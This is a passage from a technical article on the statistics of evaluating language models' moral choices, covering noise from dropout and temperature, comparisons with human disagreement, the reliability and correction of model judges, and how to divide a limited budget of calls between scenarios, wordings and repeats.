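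Part of the increase could be an artifact of the random damage. Suppose a model gives the same choice a probability of 0.7 in every scenario, and the evaluator runs each scenario once, using a different randomly damaged copy of the model each time. If the damage moves the probability to 0.9 in half the runs and 0.5 in the other half, the mutual information rises from zero to 0.15 bits, even though the content of the scenario has no influence. To separate the effect of the damage from the effect of the content, the evaluator would have to run every scenario through many damaged copies.

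### How noise alone brings models closer to people

There is also a simpler explanation for the shorter distances. If noise reverses a random share q of a model's choices, every effect shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2q. Suppose people's preference for sparing the young is 0.5 and a model's is 0.9. Reversing a tenth of the model's choices lowers its effect to 0.72 and nearly halves the gap. A model with the opposite preference, −0.4, also moves closer, to −0.32. Only a model whose preference has the right direction but is already too weak moves away. Across all nine dimensions, a little shrinkage reduces the distance whenever

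Σ (model effect)² > Σ (model effect × human effect)

This condition holds for any model whose preferences are, on the whole, more extreme than people's or opposed to them. Such a model's preferences would get closer to people's without the model having learned anything about which dilemmas are hard.

Survey researchers know this effect from human data. The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes at once. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random noise. According to *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, the documentation of a software package called projoint that corrects the bias that such noise causes, uncorrected noise "falsely suggests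 indifference". Projoint corrects average marginal component effects, the measure that Kwon and colleagues use. The human averages from the Moral Machine probably contain such noise as well, so a noisier model may come closer to them by reproducing the effects of careless clicking as well as those of moral hesitation.

The study's small comparison with human answers has the same weakness. Three people answered 100 of the questions, and the researchers compared their average choices with those of Qwen3-1.7B. Dropout reduced the mean squared error from 0.369 to 0.263. But if the two choices count as 0 and 1, a program that returned 0.5 for every question would have an error of at most 0.25.

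Shrinkage can't explain why Qwen3-8B tended to save the smaller group without dropout but preferred to save the larger one with it. Multiplying an effect by a positive number never changes its sign, and reversing choices at random changes it only if more than half are reversed. This is a single example, though, and the same model's biases on fitness, gender and social status became weaker, as expected from shrinkage. A direct test would replace a random share of the original model's answers with coin tosses until they were as noisy as the answers with dropout. If the answers with dropout were still closer to people's, dropout would be doing more than weakening the models' preferences. Another useful baseline would be the distance for a model that tosses a coin every time, which the published table of distances doesn't include.

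Kwon and colleagues are cautious about using dropout in practice. They report that it can make alignment worse on age and species, and they would prefer models to learn from their training data which cases people are uncertain about. They also warn that more variance in a model's choices may be undesirable when the stakes are high. A hospital would have good reason to object if two patients in the same position received different decisions by chance.

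### Temperature changes the size of the split

The entropy of a model's answers also depends on temperature, a setting that has nothing to do with ethics. The table shows this effect in the nurse's case when the choice depends on a single token.

| Temperature | Probability of reporting | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

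If two hospitals run the same model, one at temperature 1 and the other at 0.4, its answers have almost twice as much entropy in the first hospital. That difference is a poor reason to conclude that the model has more moral doubts there. A defender of the fourth view can choose temperature 1 as the standard, because the software then samples from the network's unaltered probabilities. That makes comparisons fair, but many studies use other settings. Kwon and colleagues calculated entropy from unaltered probabilities but sampled answers at 0.6 or 0.7 for the comparison with people.

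Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness from a model's answers, but it does not necessarily reveal the model's real opinion. It can also increase the variance between questions, which repeated sampling cannot reduce. Miller imagines a true-or-false test in which the probability of a correct answer, at temperature 1, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0, which triples that variance to 1/4.

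Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In Miller's second example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. At temperature 0, three quarters of them become 1, so the mean rises to 3/4. The variance between questions increases about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

The first example also shows why mutual information is a poor measure of doubt. At temperature 1, the total entropy of one bit consists of 0.72 bits of conditional entropy and 0.28 bits of mutual information. At temperature 0, conditional entropy is zero and mutual information is the full bit. Mutual information has more than tripled, even though the model now gives the same answer every time it gets the same question.

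### One model's split and disagreement among people

Even at a fixed temperature, a probability of 0.5 can mean several things. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) encountered this problem in *SCRUPLES* when they trained language models to predict Reddit users' votes on who was in the wrong. Their dataset has about 32,000 personal stories and 625,000 judgments, from the same forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva later used. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 that the story's author is wrong, it may be predicting an even chance that the whole community will blame the author, or predicting with certainty that half the community will.

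An ordinary output layer gives one probability per verdict and can't distinguish these cases. Lourie and colleagues replaced it with a layer that gives one positive number α for each verdict. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible division of the votes is. The expected share of votes for verdict j is

α_j / (sum of all α)

and the size of the sum expresses how sure the prediction is. With two verdicts, α values of 1 and 1 make every division of the votes equally plausible. Values of 50 and 50 also predict an even split but give a 95% chance that the true share lies between about 0.40 and 0.60.

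The new layer slightly improved the predictions of two small models from before the chatbot era. For RoBERTa, the better of the two, prediction error (cross-entropy) on the stories fell from 1.046 to 1.030, against an estimated best possible value of 0.742. Most of this gain may come from training on all the votes rather than only the majority verdict, because a standard layer trained on the vote shares did equally well on the development data. The distinction still matters for repeated sampling, because a chatbot's 70/30 split is a single number per scenario and doesn't show whether the model is unsure of the answer or is reproducing a known division of opinion.

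Some researchers treat disagreement among people as error. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, studied more than 100,000 texts in which nearly 700 annotators had marked moral themes such as care or loyalty. Their statistical model assumes that each text has one true label and estimates how often each annotator, including a language model, misses a theme or finds one that isn't there. People missed themes in 52.7% of cases on average and language models in 19.4%, while the language models raised slightly more false alarms. But an annotator who sees no theme in an ambiguous text hasn't made a mistake, and the method can't record that. It also measures disagreement between annotators, so it doesn't show how much one model's answers would vary.

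Dickerson and colleagues compare the spread in people's answers with the spread in a model's repeated answers. They asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 to make 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model made all 14 choices 60 times at temperature 1. Across the choices, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. For the eight models with published figures, the share ranged from 0.24% for Llama-3.3-70B, or two answers in 840, to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

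As in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, the human percentage measures disagreement between people, who may each have been sure of their choice. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison because one deployed system may advise a whole population, so its answers should reflect the range of views in that population. This is a reason to compare the distributions, but the spread then describes the system's advice, as in the first view, and 17.3% still doesn't measure anyone's doubt.

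A second experiment comes closer to measuring doubt, because respondents could toss a coin instead of choosing a patient. People took this option across nearly all the questions. The models rarely did, even when the researchers replaced it with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the coin most often, but still much less than people did. A model that is uncertain which patient to choose could be expected to take such an option at least sometimes.

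The researchers also trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Before training, none of the models chose the coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed the coin. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate. The test may be too strict to support that conclusion. Suppose people toss the coin in a quarter of their answers and nothing about the patients predicts when. A model that had learned this perfectly would also toss it a quarter of the time, and three quarters of its tosses would be in cases where the person had chosen a patient. The best of the trained models predicted 65.8% of decisions, about the same as two conventional statistical models fitted to the same data (66.6%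 and 64.4%), so there may have been little more to learn from the descriptions of the patients.

The study's temperature check is also a reason for caution. In one question, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two DeepSeek models always gave the kidney to the lighter drinker at temperature 1, and always to the heavier drinker at temperatures 0 and 2. Temperature cannot change which option is more probable when the choice is a single token. The same reversal in models from three companies suggests that the researchers presented or recorded the question differently across temperatures.

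### What models state about their confidence

An evaluator can also ask a model how confident it is. This is more direct than inferring doubt from sampled answers, but the stated number may only reflect a habit of phrasing. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a small model from 2024 answered variations of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever saves several people but kills one. In one set of prompts, it rated its confidence at 8 or 9 out of 10 every time. All 31 answers in the wider set included a rating, but only some recommended an action. The others made no definite choice, which makes their confidence ratings hard to interpret.

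Larger models do better, at least at recognizing when people disagree. Dillion and colleagues collected moral ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 Americans and asked three GPT models to rate the same scenarios and state their confidence. GPT-5 was less confident where people's ratings varied more (correlation −0.44). Its confidence was unrelated to how far its own rating was from the human average (−0.02), and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident when its rating was further from that average. These models' stated confidence therefore resembles a prediction of how much people disagree more than an estimate of how reliable their own ratings are.

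Asking for that forecast directly worked at least as well. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of human ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the true values. Dillion and colleagues also drew 500 answers per scenario from each of four models at temperature 1, and the distributions of these answers were among the poorest matches to the human one. Asking GPT-5 what share of people would choose each rating gave a much better match. So a model can have information about moral disagreement that hardly affects the spread of its answers, and an evaluator who looked only at the spread would underestimate what the model can report.

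### Evidence that could settle the question

If a split reflects doubt, as the fourth view holds, other signs of doubt should occur with it. Other explanations of a split don't predict this. The scenarios with the most evenly divided forced choices should also be those where the model, in separate calls, states low confidence, asks for more information or takes an option to abstain. The evaluator would need to test this within each model, because some models are more decisive than others on everything. In the kidney study, models hardly ever abstained, which counts against the view, but they also had few splits to explain.

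If a split reflects doubt, it should also change when the moral reasons change. An evaluator could write ten versions of the nurse's case in which the harm to the patient rises from none to severe. If the model weighs the harm against the colleague's plea, its answers should shift gradually from silence to reporting and split evenly at about the point where it rates the two as equally strong. That point should stay roughly the same when the wording changes. If the answers divide 70/30 at every level of harm, or if the even split moves whenever the options change order, the format explains the split better than doubt does.

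To compare a model with people, evaluators need repeated answers from the same individuals. The kidney study draws on an earlier experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, who asked 150 people allocation questions over several sessions to see how stable their preferences were. These data show how often a person changes their mind about an unchanged case. If a model's answers varied most on the cases where individuals change their minds, that would be better evidence for the fourth view than if they varied most on the cases where people disagree with each other.

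## When another model grades the answers

An open question such as "What should the nurse do?" lets a model give reasons, express doubts or propose a compromise. But each answer is then several paragraphs long, and a simple matching rule can't score it. A test with 200 scenarios and ten repeats produces 2,000 such answers, so evaluators often use a model judge to check each one against the rubric.

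The judge is also a language model, so its grade is another random draw. The same answer may pass in one grading and fail in the next. A judge can also be consistently too strict or too lenient, and repeated grading won't reveal that.

### Repeating the answer, the grading or both

Suppose one point in the rubric is whether the answer considers the safety of later patients. The evaluator draws three answers to the nurse's case, and the judge grades each three times. The table shows two invented outcomes.

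| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent judge | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Inconsistent judge | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |

The consistent judge gives an answer the same grade every time, so all the variation comes from the model, which seems to have left later patients out of one answer. With the inconsistent judge, the three answers may be equally good, and the variation comes from the grading. If the evaluator had graded each answer only once, the two cases could have looked identical. Grading a single answer many times would have measured the judge's inconsistency but not the model's.

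With M answers to a scenario and R gradings of each answer, the variance of the average grade is

a/M + g/(M × R)

where a is the variance between answers and g is the variance among gradings of the same answer. The formula has the same form as the one for wordings and repeats, so more gradings reduce only the second term, and the evaluator can separate a from g by the same subtraction.

Statisticians call this design nested, because each grading belongs to one answer. In a crossed design, the same judges, such as three different models, grade every answer, which also shows whether one judge is stricter than the others.

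*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses a nested design to test how well models understand office documents, a task with no moral content. Three models each answered 120 questions three times. A panel of three model judges then graded each set of answers three times, deciding by majority whether the answers made each of 5,414 claims that experts had listed.

| Model | Score | Standard deviation between answer sets | Standard deviation between gradings |
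|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.45 points | 0.15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.25 points | 0.15 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.37 points | 0.18 points |

The standard deviation between answer sets was about 1.6 to 3.1 times the one between gradings. Because the formula adds variances, the answers contributed roughly three to nine times as much as the gradings. These ratios are rough, because a standard deviation estimated from three values can easily be off by a factor of two.

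The ratios may also be less favorable in an ethics test. The panel's majority vote reduces the effect of the judges' inconsistency on the score, and averaging over thousands of claims reduces it further. Deciding whether an answer contains a given fact is also easier than deciding whether it weighs loyalty against honesty sensibly.

Shaik and colleagues compute their confidence intervals from the three answer sets rather than pooling the nine runs. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, this gives a margin of ±1.1 points, instead of the ±0.3 that pooling would have given.

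### How often a fixed judge changes its verdict

Many evaluators set the judge's temperature to 0 and assume that its grades are reproducible. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested this assumption with four judges on Google's cloud platform. Ten models each answered once every prompt from two general tests of helpfulness, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). Each judge then compared every answer with a fixed reference answer ten times, with identical inputs, at temperature 0 and with its model version unchanged.

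The flip rate here is the chance that two runs of the same judge give different verdicts on the same comparison.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These were probably close calls. The equivalent in an ethics test would be answers that only partly meet a criterion.

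Most of this noise averaged out in the total scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top three and the top five contained the same models in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs of the judge for any published ranking, along with the flip rate and results from a second judge from a different model family. Five runs are enough to show that a judge is inconsistent, but they provide little information about any single answer. Five identical grades are compatible, by the Wilson interval, with a judge that would give that grade only 57% of the time.

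The flip rates may be too low, and Claude Haiku 4.5 less consistent than it looks, because the platform could have returned stored verdicts for repeated requests. The experiment did nothing to prevent this. The study also measures only whether a judge repeats its verdicts, not whether those verdicts are correct.

### Differences between judges

Suppose a judge passes every answer that contains the words "patient safety", even when the answer mentions patient safety only to dismiss it. Ten gradings of such an answer would all agree, so repeated grading would give a precise estimate of the wrong score.

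Comparing judges can expose this kind of bias. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used three judges from different companies to grade the same 200 outputs for each of several criteria. It also ran one judge, GPT-4o Mini, ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Depending on the criterion, the typical standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.043 to 0.054 among GPT-4o Mini's repeated grades and 0.100 to 0.221 among the three judges, or two to four times as large.

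Most of that difference was systematic. On faithfulness (whether an answer stays within what its source supports), GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest grade to 90% of the outputs. It counted an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences.

The choice of grader also affected results on the part of the benchmark closest to ethics, which measures how positively models write about values in the German constitution, such as freedom. When a language model judged the texts, small models scored lower than larger ones. When Dalerci and colleagues used a metric built on GottBERT, a German text model, small models scored highest on most of the values.

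A judge may also favor its own company's models. In Ayyagari's experiment, only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. But the experiment cut some long answers short, which may also explain the disagreement. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant favoritism in their three judges. Disagreement between judges proves that at least one is biased, but the evaluator needs grades from people to find out which.

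### Correcting the observed rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate from an imperfect test how common a disease is. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails. An answer counts as good if a person would pass it.

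The answers that pass are the good ones the judge recognizes plus the bad ones it lets through:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 74% of a model's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The true pass rate is then (0.74 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.54/0.70, or about 0.77. The judge wrongly fails about 8% of all answers and wrongly passes about 5%, so its pass rate is about three points below the true one.

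The bias depends on the true rate. This judge's errors cancel out when two thirds of the answers are good. Its score is too low above that rate and too high below it, so models look more alike than they are. If two models have true rates of 0.40 and 0.90, the judge's scores are 0.48 and 0.83, which shrinks the gap from 50 points to 35.

Correcting the score widens its interval because dividing by 0.70 enlarges the random error along with the signal. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad answers at the same rate, so the score can't be corrected.

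The correction needs more error rates when there are more than two possible verdicts. For the five verdicts in the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the evaluator would have to estimate 20 rates, one for each way the judge could mistake one verdict for another. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts 1,000 papers into six grades and overuses the middle ones. It put an average of 312 papers in the "weak accept" category, where 250 belonged. With 200 human labels, the correction reduced the average to 265, but the standard error rose from 2 papers to 12.

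### The price of a small calibration set

An evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. The uncertainty of these estimates adds to that of the score. With n answers graded only by the judge, m₁ calibration answers that people passed and m₀ that they failed, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

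[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The table applies this to 1,000 independent answers, with half the calibration set good and half bad.

| Calibration answers | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (uncorrected score) | 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.92 |
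| 200 | 0.77 | 0.69 to 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it ends at 0.767, just below the true rate of 0.771. With 10,000 answers, it would run from 0.73 to 0.75 and miss the true rate by more. Grading more answers can't narrow the corrected interval beyond a certain point, because the calibration terms do not depend on n.

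Human grades may give a more precise estimate on their own than when they are used to correct the judge. If people graded 200 randomly chosen answers and the evaluator averaged their grades, the margin would be 0.058 on either side. Using the same 200 grades to correct the judge gives a margin of 0.075. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the corrected score to be more precise than human grades alone. To meet it, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.854 on both, even with unlimited answers to judge.

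They tested seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. None met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier task. Grading moral answers is probably closer in difficulty to Chatbot Arena.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction gets more out of the same human grades. Prediction-powered inference uses the judge's average grade and subtracts the average error that the judge makes on a random sample that people have also graded:

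estimate = judge's average on the ungraded answers − average of (judge's grade − human grade) on the sample

If the judge passes 74% of the sample and people pass 77%, the average error is −0.03 and the estimate is 0.74 + 0.03 = 0.77. PPI++ refines this method by multiplying the judge's grades by a weight chosen to minimize the variance. The weight is one in the ordinary version, and setting it to zero would ignore the judge. In the example with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human grades, the margin is 0.055 for the ordinary version and 0.046 for PPI++, with a weight of about 0.53. Both margins are smaller this time than the 0.058 from human grades alone.

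Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the epidemiologists' correction in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. They split the data at random 1,000 times and checked how often each method's 90% interval contained the win rate calculated from all the human votes.

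For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected interval missed the human win rate in all 1,000 splits. Every split reused the same 400 to 500 votes, so the uncorrected score hardly changed, and its interval was bound to miss nearly every time once the bias exceeded the margin of error. The 1,000 misses are therefore weaker evidence than 1,000 independent failures would be. The intervals from the epidemiologists' correction always contained the human win rate, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. The PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the human win rate about as often as they should.

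Lee and colleagues still prefer the older correction because it works when the share of good answers differs between the calibration set and the test. Suppose an evaluator calibrates the judge from the worked example on a set where only half the answers are good. The judge passes 55% of all the answers in that set, so its average error is +0.05. Prediction-powered inference then lowers the test score from 0.74 to 0.69, although the score should go up. The older correction still gives 0.77 because it uses only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to adjust the score.

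That advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates in both sets. In the data from Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.2's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.46 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.14 when the opponent was Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 human votes, so chance may explain part of the difference. But if a judge scores one model's answers too highly because of their style, calibrating it on another model's answers won't correct the error. Collecting human grades for a random sample of every tested model's answers avoids both problems but costs more.

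### When people disagree about the right grade

Both corrections treat the human grades as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. That assumption is reasonable for an arithmetic problem, but two careful people may disagree about whether an answer to the nurse's case gives the colleague's plea too much weight. Even in the simpler task of sorting the Reddit replies by verdict, graders agreed on only about two thirds of them.

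When the human grades contain errors, the correction can make an accurate score worse. Suppose a judge is always right and passes 74% of the answers, but people misgrade 10% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. People then pass only 69%. Measured against their grades, the judge appears to have a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.76, and the correction changes its score from the true value of 0.74 to 0.69.

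An evaluator can reduce such slips by having several people grade each answer and using the majority grade, but this doesn't remove real disagreement. If 60% of people would pass an answer and 40% would fail it, two randomly chosen panels of three reach the same majority grade only 54% of the time. The corrected score estimates what a majority of such a panel would decide, so the evaluator has to say who was on the panel and how they were chosen.

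Evaluators can also keep the disagreement in the grades. If three of five people pass an answer, its human grade is 0.6. Prediction-powered inference works with such fractions without modification, because it only averages differences. The estimand becomes the average share of people who would pass the model's answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the estimand may need such a definition where graders systematically disagree. As with action likelihoods, the evaluator would also need to show how the shares are distributed, since the same average can arise whether people split on every answer or on only a few.

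A more cautious evaluator can report how often graders agree without claiming that they are right. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) do this for part of their results in *EvalMORAAL*. They asked 20 models how acceptable various behaviors are in a given country and drew five ratings with explanations for each question. The other 19 models then marked each model's explanations as valid or invalid. The graders' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two graders), was 0.67.

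These marks served only as a quality check. A biased judge could not distort the main score, which was the correlation between a model's ratings and people's average answers in two international surveys. The two measures sometimes diverged. OpenAI's o1-mini had the lowest correlation of all 20 models with one of the surveys, yet its peers accepted 76% of its explanations. The judges saw the explanations without the names of the country or the topic, so they could assess whether the reasoning was coherent but could hardly tell whether it was true of that country. Models with similar training may also miss the same errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The survey averages record what people in a country think and don't measure whether those views are right.

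### When the rubric itself is in dispute

A detailed rubric can remove most of the moral judgment from grading. MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas, includes criteria that philosophers wrote for each case. The judge only has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, such as naming the people whom a decision affects. People can check the judge's decisions without agreeing on how to resolve the dilemma, though they may still disagree about which criteria belong in the rubric.

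In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) found that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's rule that a rubric should be general. When they rewrote those rubrics to follow the rule and graded the original answers again with the same judge, scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. By comparison, repeated grading moved the totals in the office-document test by only a few tenths of a point. Calibrating the judge would not settle which MoReBench score is right, because sensitivity and specificity describe how well a judge applies a rubric, and a judge could apply either version perfectly.

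Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. The judge found 89% of the human rubrics' content in the rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the model's free-text answers had scored only 71%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the usual test underestimates what models know about moral problems. However, Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, reached 81% with its rubrics and only 54% with its answers. The rubric task therefore hardly separates a weak model from a strong one, perhaps because a long list of considerations will match most of what a philosopher wrote. Scoring free-text answers separates the models better, but it also penalizes a model for leaving out considerations that a good adviser might reasonably omit.

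## How to divide a limited number of calls

An evaluator limited to 2,400 calls could present 2,400 scenarios once each, 200 scenarios in six wordings with two repeats, or 200 scenarios in one wording with twelve repeats. These plans differ widely in precision, because repeats don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from variation between scenarios or between wordings.

### A formula with four terms

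Suppose the evaluator uses the same F wordings for all n scenarios and draws M repeats of each combination. If the scenarios and wordings are random samples of the kinds that the score should describe, then

SE² = scenario variance/n + wording variance/F + scenario-by-wording variance/(nF) + repeat variance/(nFM)

This adds two terms for wording to the earlier decomposition into scenarios and repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* gives a version that also includes terms for temperature and model judges.

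Scenario variance is how much the model's score differs from one scenario to another, averaged over wordings. Wording variance is how much a wording raises or lowers the score on all scenarios. Adding scenarios can't cancel such a shift, so this term is divided only by F. Scenario-by-wording variance covers wording effects that differ between scenarios, such as a template that favors reporting in the nurse's case but has the opposite effect in a case about a broken promise. These effects tend to cancel over the nF combinations of scenario and wording. Repeat variance is the mean sampling variance of a single answer.

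The last term depends only on the total number of calls, so every way of dividing 2,400 calls gives the same value. An extra repeat reduces only this term, while using that call for a new scenario or a new wording reduces it just as much and reduces other terms too. If the number of calls is the only limit, repeats are therefore never the best way to make an average more precise.

### A budget of 2,400 calls

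Suppose the four variances are 0.0267, 0.0009, 0.02 and 0.1124. They add up to 0.16, the variance of a single answer from a model with a mean score of 0.80. With 200 scenarios, 6 wordings and 2 repeats, the formula gives

0.0267/200 + 0.0009/6 + 0.02/1,200 + 0.1124/2,400 = 0.000347

and the square root is 0.0186.

| Scenarios | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 12 | 0.0344 |
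| 2,400 | 1 | 1 | 0.0311 |
| 200 | 6 | 2 | 0.0186 |
| 400 | 6 | 1 | 0.0165 |
| 200 | 12 | 1 | 0.0162 |
| 240 | 10 | 1 | 0.0160 |

Using the second repeat's calls for either more wordings or more scenarios lowers the standard error by about 12%. The wording variance is by far the smallest of the four, but it causes nearly all the error in the plan with 2,400 scenarios because that plan uses only one wording, so the variance is not averaged down. The last three plans are almost equally good, so the exact split matters little once the evaluator has several wordings and a few hundred scenarios.

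If each of the 200 scenarios has its own twelve paraphrases, the wording variance is also divided by nF, and the standard error falls further, to 0.0137. An evaluator can't do the same with fixed templates, because it would require inventing thousands of them.

*Hidden Measurement Error* compared similar plans on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. One plan asked each question three times in one wording, and another asked each question once. A third used a pilot of 30 questions to decide which calls to make next. At every budget, the plan with three repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-guided plan. The single-call plan stopped improving once it had used every question, while the pilot-guided plan added new wordings and eventually had about half the single-call plan's error. Moral scenarios may have a different mix of variances, which is a reason to run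 a pilot on them.

When language models grade the answers, differences in how they rate particular models add error that shrinks only with more judges. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analyzed 350,000 grades and found that two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77 on one popular test of chat models.

### Estimating the variances with a pilot

A pilot might consist of 40 scenarios in 6 wordings with 2 repeats, or 480 calls. For each of the 240 combinations, the evaluator computes the proportion p̂ of answers with the verdict in question. The spread within combinations gives the repeat variance:

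repeat variance = average of M × p̂(1 − p̂)/(M − 1)

The next step is to compare each proportion with the value that its scenario and wording would predict if their effects simply added up:

residual = p̂ − scenario average − wording average + overall average

Squaring the residuals, adding them up and dividing by (n − 1)(F − 1) gives a quantity Q, which contains both the scenario-by-wording variance and some sampling noise. The other three variances follow by subtraction:

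scenario-by-wording variance = Q − repeat variance/M

scenario variance = variance of the scenario averages − Q/F

wording variance = variance of the wording averages − Q/n

A negative result counts as zero. The subtraction again needs at least two repeats, and Anand used three for this reason.

The pilot's estimate of the wording variance is rough because it is based on six averages. A variance computed from six values has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. Even an evaluator who finds almost no wording variance in a pilot should therefore use several wordings in the main test.

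Each repeated call also has to return a newly generated response. In Anand's experiment, the service that relayed the requests initially returned a stored copy of an earlier response for 99.8% of the repeated calls, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand found the fault because the log recorded an identifier for each response.

### When repeats are still worth buying

Even unlimited repeats add little precision to the average score of a decisive model. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval around the average score by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the least consistent. Many recent models are similarly decisive on moral scenarios.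 However, Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3. Results would vary more at a temperature of 1, so repeats would help more.

Repeats become more attractive when new scenarios are expensive. In a test with one wording, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of repeats as

M = √((repeat variance × cost of a scenario) / (scenario variance × cost of a call))

In their data, repeats became worthwhile once adding a new problem used more of the budget than about 3.5 calls, and five runs per problem were best when it used as much as about 88 calls. A moral scenario that several people have to check may use more than that. If it uses as much as 200 calls, the best number of repeats is about 32 when the repeat variance is five times the scenario variance, and 10 for a decisive model whose repeat variance is half the scenario variance. Different wordings of the same scenario would improve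 the average more than identical repeats, so repeats make sense here only if suitable wordings are also scarce.

The evaluator may also have few scenarios and no way to add more. If a hospital wants to know how a model handles its own 12 standard cases, the scenario term disappears, and only more wordings and repeats can reduce the error.

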